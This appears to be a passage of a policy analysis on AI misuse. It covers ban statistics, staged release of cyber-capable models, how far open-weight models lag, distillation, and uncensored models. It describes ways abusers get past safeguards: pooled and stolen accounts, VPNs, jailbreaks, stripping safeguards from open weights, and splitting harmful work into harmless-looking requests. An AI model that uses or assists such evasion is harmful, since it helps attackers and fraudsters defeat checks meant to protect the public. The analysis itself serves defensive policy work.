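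Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. About two thirds (560) used Claude to develop malware, and a similar share used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network). Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The number of methods a user tried was a poor guide to risk. The typical account used 16. The user behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used 30, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk users, but received the maximum risk score of 100. This user had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human involvement. A monitoring system that only counted suspicious requests might have ranked this account with the medium-risk ones, so Anthropic is developing signals that capture how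 requests fit together.

The share of users at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think people are attempting more dangerous things without becoming more skilled. As evidence, they report that searching for accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common, while developing malware and other tools became 12% less common. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

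A change in who is in the sample could have the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab bans 400 hackers in the first half of a year, of whom 134 (33.5%) are at medium risk or higher. In the second half, better filters discourage 161 of the 266 low-risk users, and the lab bans everyone else as before. The higher-risk share of bans rises to 56% (134 of 239) because a safeguard worked, even though the number of higher-risk users hasn't changed. The change in methods suggests that some of Anthropic's increase is real, but the figures don't show how much.

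The sample is also tiny next to the 1.45 million accounts that Anthropic banned, for all reasons, in the second half of 2025 alone.

### Few cases on the most restricted models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from hacking and fraud to surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they show what capable abusers can do but are weak evidence of what typical abusers do.

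One group, whose activity is consistent with public reporting on the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Defenders have traditionally made attackers' work harder by detecting their tools and forcing them to build new ones, but Anthropic worries that AI now makes the rebuilding easy.

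These operations used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of distillation (copying a model's abilities into another model). This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards on those models work. Fable was available to the public for little more than two of the nine months, and Mythos went only to vetted users. The attackers may also not have needed either model, since they were already stealing data on a large scale with the others. The report does not show that anyone tried Fable, failed and switched to Opus. But if anyone did, the substitute came from the same company, so a lab that tightens the safeguards on its best model should also check what its older models will do.

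### What blocked and banned users do next

A lab usually loses sight of people once it has banned them. The clearest record of what a user did after being refused comes from a case in which the user kept the account for a while. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

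The refusal therefore didn't stop the campaign, but the campaign achieved little. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views each, and the most popular meme it found on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. Better planning might not have helped. In another operation, views of AI-generated posts from a single batch ranged from almost none to tens of thousands, and OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts posting them probably mattered more than the use of AI.

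The case also shows a drawback of banning users quickly. OpenAI learned from the user's status reports about an effort involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, some of it run with Chinese models on the operators' own machines. It would have learned much less if it had closed the account after the first refusal. However, ChatGPT continued to edit the user's reports while the account stayed open.

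Some banned users return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "recidivism" by an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back to ChatGPT and used it to write video prompts apparently intended for other models. Other users evade regional restrictions. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably run from China, where OpenAI doesn't offer its services. Their operators used VPNs to hide their location. They could have used Chinese open-weight models, which nobody could have banned them from using, and OpenAI doesn't know why they didn't. But the trouble they took to use ChatGPT suggests that they considered the alternatives worse or less convenient, in which case losing access would hinder such users somewhat.

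Better-organized abusers plan for bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group found state-linked hackers and criminals pooling accounts from several AI companies, automating the creation of new ones, and passing requests through intermediaries that hide who sent them. Some exploited free trials, so the AI companies bore the cost of the abuse.

The value of a ban depends on how long an account survives and how long the abuser takes to replace it. If a lab needs 20 days to detect an abuser who needs one day to get a new account, the abuser can work for 20 days out of every 21, or about 95% of the time. If the lab cuts detection time to one day, the share falls to 50%. An abuser with spare accounts loses almost no time, although the spares cost money and the lab may be able to link them and ban them together. Faster detection alone is not enough against professionals. Labs also have to make new accounts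 harder to get, and the extra checks will inconvenience honest customers too.

Stolen accounts get around those checks. The September report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. They stole the keys that let one victim's software use AI models, then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. Identity checks don't help much because the customer is genuine. Cutting off the key stops the attacker, but it also cuts off the victim's own software.

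AI is only a small part of some influence operations. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operatives set up a fake research center in Latin America and recruited local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what the center published seems to have been the employees' own research. OpenAI banned the operatives' accounts, but the center didn't need ChatGPT to keep publishing.

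### Why ban counts can't measure harm

The number of bans depends on how many abusive accounts exist and what share of them the lab detects. Suppose a lab has 1,000 abusive accounts each year and detects 300 of them in the first year and 600 in the second. Bans double even though the amount of attempted abuse hasn't changed. A critic could present the increase as a rise in abuse, and the lab could present it as a success. Replacement accounts also inflate the count, since one person who opens ten accounts in succession adds ten bans. Quicker detection would lead that person to open more accounts, which would raise the total further.

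Misuse that no lab detects doesn't appear in the figures. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool. Google's analysts were highly confident that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw, partly because the attackers' code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. They didn't think the model was Gemini. Google knew about the case because its analysts had the code, and the case may never have appeared in any company's list of banned accounts.

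Even when a lab catches someone, it sees only part of what they did. An AI company may see a scammer's translation requests, while a messaging service carries the conversation and a bank handles the payment. In February, OpenAI described a romance scam whose operators may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. Those figures came from what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't verify them. Companies do share leads on particular groups, as WhatsApp did in the Poipet case. But unless someone follows all banned users to see how many resume elsewhere, the displaced share of blocked harm (s) remains unknown.

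Investigators could better estimate how much abuse their classifiers miss by examining a random sample of accounts, and companies could compare records to find out how many banned users reappear with a competitor. Both would involve closer scrutiny of people who have done nothing wrong. Klyman warned in 2024 that this kind of monitoring could lead to privacy breaches if companies don't protect the data well.

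## Staged release and what the delay buys

Filters and bans restrict people who already have access to a model, while a staged release lets the lab decide who gets access first. The case for this is clearest in cybersecurity, because a model that can find flaws in a web browser is useful both to the company that makes the browser and to thieves. The company needs time to fix the flaws and get a new version onto people's computers, so the lab lets the company's engineers use the model first. By the time the lab opens the model to more people, or another developer publishes an open-weight model with the same abilities, thieves have fewer flaws to exploit. How much this helps depends on how long the head start lasts and how much defenders get done in that time.

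### From GPT-2 to Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld it for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI first published a version less than a tenth the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two researchers from Brown University had published a replica. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that its caution had worked or that the danger had been small.

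Delaying a model's release could do little about fake news, because no update can make fake news harmless. Delay can do more about software flaws, because fixing a flaw also protects against every later model.

OpenAI hosted GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, and never published its weights. It admitted customers from a waiting list, which it dropped in late 2021. This became the usual pattern for the strongest models. Its advantage is that the lab can reverse each step.

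Anthropic applied staged release to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described the model as able to surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers had fixed both before the announcement.

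On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. Within ten days, it released Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5, to the public. The fully restricted stage lasted about two months. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's less restricted models.

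OpenAI released its specialized cyber models through the verified-access program, but that spring it sold the general-purpose GPT-5.5, with filters, to ordinary customers. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. From then on, keeping such skills from attackers depended on OpenAI's filters as well as Anthropic's list of partners.

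### What the first users found and fixed

By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These companies were working on their own code, so they could fix it without waiting for anyone else.

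Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. This work was slower. The model flags a possible flaw, a security firm checks whether it is real and writes a report, and the maintainers have to design a fix. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

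The backlog has grown since. According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), the company's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November 2. Security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, including over 3,000 that had not been independently checked. It knew of fixes for 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, called the results "a staggering failure." In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity counted only 217 fixes in the ledger that accompanies the dashboard, 15 of them added since early September. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault,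 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

Some of this criticism is unfair. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that when partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix their own products, the fixes don't appear in the ledger. More than half of the ledger's entries were less than two months old in November, so maintainers had had little time to deal with them. The small number of exploited flaws could mean that the flaws were unimportant, but a program that gets flaws fixed before attackers learn about them should also produce few exploited ones.

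Garrity's complaint about workload is stronger. In October Anthropic began letting maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves. This spares Anthropic the checking that had been slowing it down, but a maintainer like Stenberg then has to find out which reports are wrong. The burden shifts to maintainers, although those who request scans have at least agreed to it.

### How long the head start lasts

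Attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a staged release delays them only until an open-weight model can do the same work. AISI measured this lag in two ways in a July 2026 study. First, it gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, which test single skills such as working out how a program works by taking it apart. Eighteen of the tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight required an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

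AISI also ran models through "The Last Ones," a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November. Together the two tests put the lag at four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

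The open models were cheaper too. AISI estimated that a full run on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either version of Opus, so an attacker could afford almost twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2 on the same budget.

The simulated network has no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't imply success against a well-defended company. AISI had few such networks and treats their results as weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts more weight on the network results in *Import AI 465* and suspects that open-weight models generalize less well than their scores on short tasks suggest. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

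A larger uncertainty is that the study matched open models with hosted ones from February and earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 followed in April with some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

A joint British and American test gave an early indication in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, which it completed once in ten attempts, while the best US models had done so six or seven times in ten.

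The gap was wider on a benchmark built from 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. With their safeguards switched off, the best US models ran code of their choice, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent registration rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their most capable cyber models.

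eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives scores that Z.ai reported. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, the Chrome benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. If these figures are right, the open model had caught up at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. In Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier had already denied in June that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. This is a fairly good situation for defenders, who mostly need to find flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them.

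A newer estimate suggests that the lag in cyber skills has stopped shrinking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best hosted models. The difference from AISI's range is small enough that the choice of tests could explain it.

The lag is shorter in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on December 3 that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a score on a general index that a hosted model first achieved 93 days earlier. But this index probably understates the cyber lag. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on it when Moonshot published the model's weights, yet did far worse than the best US models at hacking.

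### What a month is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model exposes 1,000 flaws and that defenders fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month. After T months they have fixed a share of 1 − e^(−rT), where r is the repair rate. If r is 0.2, they fix about 18% of the remaining flaws each month, which adds up to about 33% of the original flaws after two months and 63% after five. If their head start shrinks from five months to two, about 670 flaws will still be open when attackers get access, instead of 368.

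Since r and T appear only as a product, defenders can make up for a shorter delay by working faster. To fix 63% of the flaws in two months, they would need an r of 0.5, two and a half times the original rate. Defenders also fix fewer flaws each month, from 181 in the first to 67 in the sixth, so a lab will find a long delay harder to justify than a short one, particularly if legitimate users are waiting for the model.

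An r of 0.2 is realistic. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports a median patching time of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days for others. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) by the median in months gives an r of about 0.24 a month for exploited flaws and 0.20 for the rest. At those rates, organizations would fix roughly 55% to 80% of the flaws during a lag of four to seven months. The figures come from February 2026, so organizations may be patching faster or slower now.

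The estimate is too optimistic for previously unknown flaws, because the 87 and 107 days begin when a flaw becomes public. Before that, someone has to find the flaw, confirm it and write a fix. Software companies conventionally allow 90 days between discovery and disclosure. If that uses up three months of a five-month head start, organizations have only two months to install the fix, and the share of flaws they fix falls from 63% to 33%. A two-week delay like Z.ai's can help a developer test its model, but organizations could fix only about 9% of flaws in that time, even if every fix were ready on the first day.

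The formula also leaves out the risk that attackers will examine a published fix to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) suggests how quickly this can happen. With a median patching time of 87 days and a constant patching rate, organizations would have patched only about 5% of their exposed systems after a week. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so the usual period of secrecy before disclosure protects people less than it used to.

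A large batch of fixes can therefore increase the risk for organizations that are slow to install them, at least for a while. Once the software company releases the fixes, a hospital with two IT staff has more updates to install and less time before attackers exploit the flaws. Anthropic acknowledged this in May, when it warned that a period of rapid discovery and slow patching "presents new risks."

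Governments can also waste the head start. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI models were months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

### Defenders outside the chosen group

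After the June expansion, about 200 organizations had access to Mythos Preview. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools. The program's reach was wider than these counts suggest, because a few companies write much of the software that everyone uses, and all of a company's customers can benefit when it fixes a flaw. Anthropic estimated that for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

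But many organizations also depend on software that no partner maintains, such as a town's billing system or a program that a factory commissioned 15 years ago. Suppose the chosen group can fix only half of the flaws in the earlier example. With r at 0.2, the group would fix 32% of all the flaws in five months, about as many as everyone would fix in two.

Staged release could also shift attacks toward smaller companies. According to Poireault, Moody's analysts expect smaller and mid-sized companies to become more worthwhile targets as AI makes attacks cheaper. If the largest companies also become harder to attack, criminals will have another reason to choose smaller ones. Glasswing could plausibly have this effect because it starts with the biggest software companies, but nobody has yet shown that it has.

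Admitting more defenders would help, but it makes leaks more likely. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks a copy was circulating online that Meta couldn't get back. Leaked access to a hosted model is less serious because the lab can cut off a stolen account, though the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had their victim's key for about three weeks. Anthropic requires new Glasswing members to meet its security requirements before they get access, which reduces this risk but probably excludes some of the organizations that most need help.

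### Distillation

A rival can also obtain a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many requests to a strong model and trains another model to imitate the answers. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models. In its September misuse report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of covertly distilling Claude through fake accounts and intermediaries. It attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July 2026, and over 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

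The labs particularly wanted the reasoning Claude writes out before it answers, because this teaches a new model more than the answers alone. Anthropic now has Claude summarize this reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. A model distilled from Claude doesn't inherit its safeguards, and Anthropic reports from its own experiments that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

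Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and its counts don't measure how much any model learned. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. That would make sense if Claude's safeguards had blocked the answers Moonshot most needed to copy. But less training on hacking would produce the same weakness, so the test results are poor evidence for either explanation.

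If Anthropic is right, distillation strengthens the case for staged release, because a lab that copies a rival's model has to wait until it can get access, while restrictions don't slow a lab that develops its models independently. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public couldn't use, so the restricted stage may have delayed copying as well as hacking.

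The protection is weaker once a lab sells a similar model to the public. According to Anthropic, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it tried to copy Fable's cyber skills but gave up because the safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US lab's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker, and they went on collecting material for a model whose weights Z.ai planned to publish. This is the clearest case of displacement in Anthropic's records, since none of the hackers in the September report are known to have made such a switch.

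How much the switch mattered depends on where GLM-5.3's skills came from. Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model to find flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. Anthropic says Z.ai's researchers built practice challenges from public data about flaws and used American models to solve them, which is compatible with Axios's report. Better safeguards on every US model could have lengthened the lag if GLM-5.3 learned mostly from those solutions, but would have made little difference if it learned mostly from its own practice.

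## Misuse that moves to open-weight models

When Fable's safeguards frustrated Z.ai's researchers, they switched to American models with weaker safeguards. Hackers and fraudsters can do the same, or they can download an open-weight model, which no company can monitor or withdraw. To misuse such a model, they need one that is capable and has weak or removable safeguards, hardware or a willing host to run it, and enough skill to use the results.

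### What it takes to switch

Open-weight models improved quickly at hacking in 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to its partners, scored 57.2%. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's tests of the next version in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. According to Vonk's summary in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. In another set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. CAISI's scores aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because CAISI gave partial credit and Anthropic counted complete exploits. Still, a hacker blocked by a frontier lab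 clearly had a much better substitute in September than in July.

The new model also needed less help. One of Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3 look for bugs in a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researcher knew what to ask for and how to recognize success, so a novice would probably do worse.

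Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and Vonk puts the cost of doing so for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Many abusers wouldn't need to remove them, since Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this comparison, but government tests of GLM-5.2 also found large gaps in its safeguards.

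Hardware is a more serious obstacle. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. CAISI ran a version that stores each parameter in one byte, so the parameters alone fill about 750 gigabytes of memory. A good gaming card has 16 to 24 gigabytes. GLM-5.3 is better at hacking and less than half the size, with 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It is still far too big for a home computer, but an abuser can rent machines or pay a company that already hosts the model. A host can add its own filters and close accounts, so renting gives an abuser less freedom than owning the hardware.

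Blocked users don't depend on Z.ai either. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable models with open weights. If one of them withheld its next model, abusers could use models from the others.

### Two tests of GLM-5.2

In August 2026 the safety nonprofit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

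CAISI's results seem to conflict with this. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make the answers less detailed. But the model never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it worked as an agent for up to 300 turns.

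The likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 refuses requests that state a bad purpose and otherwise complies. The terrorism pilot found a similar weakness in many models. Abusers can leave out the motive, so SaferAI's result better reflects what a hacker would experience. Both tests also understate the danger because they used the model as Z.ai released it.

GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct.

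An abuser whom Claude refuses may not need an open-weight model. The Next Web reported that researchers at the nonprofit Far.ai got past the safeguards of two hosted models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with hundreds of jailbreaks that each worked on many kinds of request. xAI and Google can fix their models once they learn of a jailbreak, but Z.ai can't fix copies of its open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

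### Counting altered models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) describes an attempt to count the text models on Hugging Face that lack working safeguards. A search of names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored," "jailbreak" and "roleplay" had found 8,608 model repositories from 1,303 accounts by September 9, 2025. This kind of search includes some role-play models whose makers never altered the safeguards, and misses altered models that don't use those words.

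The same study tested 20 altered models and five ordinary ones on unsafe requests. The altered models complied with 74.1% of the requests and the ordinary ones with 18.8%. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models five times their size. But the test measured only compliance, and a small model can comply with every request and still write malware that doesn't work.

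Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, instead identified uncensored models by their ancestry and training data. They collected 17,104 candidates and recorded which model each was built from and what data its maker had trained it on. A model built from an uncensored one, or trained on a collection of harmful text, is probably uncensored even if its description doesn't say so. Their classifier used these links to identify 11,598 uncensored models. They tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. On models whose status they already knew, the classifier was right about 99% of the time, compared with only 74% for a keyword search, which suggests that the count of 8,608 contains a fair number of mistakes.

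About three quarters of the 11,598 models in the larger count are compressed copies of other models, which leaves fewer than 3,000 distinct ones. The count also includes models that never had safeguards to remove. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral, is the most downloaded model in the count, with about 20 million downloads. The ten most popular models account for nearly half of all downloads. Only 413 models had descriptions or tags that mentioned offensive cybersecurity, compared with 3,446 for sexual or otherwise explicit role-play.

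Download counts are a poor measure of use. The 8,608 repositories together had 43.1 million downloads, but a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Hugging Face counts another download whenever someone fetches the model onto a new machine, so one developer with many rented servers can add hundreds, but a hosting company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. The true number of users could be much lower or much higher than the download count, and nobody knows how many of them intend harm.

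The counts do show that altered models are easy to get and that a few people distribute most of them. Five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of the downloads and 20 accounts for 85.8%. Hugging Face could make casual access harder by removing those 20 accounts, but Lin and colleagues found that a third of their uncensored models had already spread to other platforms. The most common size was about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a gaming graphics card. A model of that size can write a fraudulent rent letter, but it can't replace GLM-5.3.

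### What criminals use

Criminals have often preferred hosted models, even when they claimed to run their own. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on Xanthorox, an underground toolkit for writing malware and phishing messages. Its sellers advertised a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI." Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and disabled the accounts behind it. Google's analysts concluded that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones instead.

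Lin and colleagues found a similar preference among websites that advertise uncensored services. Of 52 sites that used uncensored open-weight models, 37 also offered models with safeguards or closed models such as GPT-4o. One role-play site, Muah.AI, reserved its stronger models, including GPT-4o, for more expensive subscriptions. Its owners evidently expected customers to pay extra for quality, even though the site's main attraction was its lack of restrictions.

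Lin and colleagues found little open trade in uncensored models on criminal forums. Of the 16,106 listings they collected from three forums, 32 involved the models they had identified. Twenty promoted finished applications, and 12 explained how to build one. They searched by model name, so they missed sellers who kept their model's name secret.

Refusals don't always drive people away. Google describes a Chinese hacking group, UNC795, that used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. Gemini refused to build the prohibited tools the group asked for, but the group kept using it for other work. In another case, malware called HONESTCUE sent Gemini requests for short programs that looked harmless on their own, so safeguards had little to detect.

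Google's evidence covers only people who use Gemini, so it would miss a group that had moved entirely to models on its own machines. It also dates from 2025, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and the best open-weight substitute available to a hacker today is far better than any UNC795 could have chosen then.

### Why people who stay are hard to interpret

Criminals might keep using hosted models because the alternatives are inconvenient or of poor quality. That would make s (the share of blocked harm whose perpetrators switch) low, and perhaps also q (the relative harm of the substitute). But they might also stay because safeguards rarely block them. In that case b is low, and their staying is weak evidence of what they would do if the lab blocked more of their work.

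Criminals can also combine uncensored and guarded models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites researchers who showed that an uncensored model and a more capable guarded one could be used together to develop ransomware. Someone doing this would look to the guarded model's lab like a customer who had accepted its refusals.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal could do 100 units of harm with an unguarded hosted model, and could use an open-weight model to do 60% of any harm that safeguards block. If safeguards block 30 units, the criminal can still do 70 with the hosted model. The open model would add 18, which may not be worth the trouble of setting it up. Now suppose the lab tightens its safeguards to block 80 units. The hosted model then allows only 20, and the open model would add 48. If that makes the setup worthwhile, the total is 68 units, barely less than the original 70, and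 honest users face stricter safeguards.

So s tends to rise as safeguards become stricter and as open models improve, and a lab that estimates it while its safeguards are loose will overestimate the benefit of tightening them. The outlook is better across a whole population of abusers, because many lack the hardware or skill to switch and would be stuck at 20 units.

The evidence supports both explanations for staying. Xanthorox and Muah.AI suggest that quality and convenience matter, while HONESTCUE suggests that safeguards often don't constrain users. A lab could learn more by tightening a filter for a random half of suspicious accounts and comparing how many in each half stop using the service, though it still wouldn't know where they went.

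### Hacking, fraud and biology

In hacking, q is probably high and still rising. If the number of complete exploits is a reasonable proxy for harm, GLM-5.3 was about 0.9 times as dangerous as Mythos Preview (50 divided by 56). In Z.ai's own results on the same benchmark, it scored about 0.7 times as high as the newer Mythos 5. These ratios ignore everything that happens after an attacker gets in, but they suggest that a competent hacker whom Fable refuses can get most of the same help elsewhere. Skilled groups can also rent the hardware, so s is likely to be highest among the people who could do the most damage. Safeguards against hacking therefore work mainly by delaying attackers until open models catch up. Barry estimates that this takes six to seven months.

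Scammers have had a good substitute for frontier models for years. The uncensored models that Lin and colleagues tested answered 79% of requests about fraud and deception, compared with 25% for models with safeguards, and a small model can write a convincing letter. Yet the scammers around Poipet used ChatGPT. Their requests for translations and friendly messages mostly looked ordinary, so the scammers had little reason to switch.

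Stricter refusals might have pushed the fraudsters to run open-weight models on their own laptops, where nobody would have seen the forged passports or passed the fraudsters' details to other companies. Labs may reduce fraud more by quietly monitoring these users and sharing what they learn than by refusing more requests to write letters. But this works only if labs act quickly on what they learn, because victims lose money while investigators watch.

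Biology is the hardest case to judge. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks and refused none of them. But someone who gets an answer still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a wrong answer could waste months of work. Lin and colleagues sorted the advertised uses of uncensored models into ten types, and the closest to biology was medical advice and anatomy, with 390 models. Their data show no sign of a market for models that help with biological weapons.

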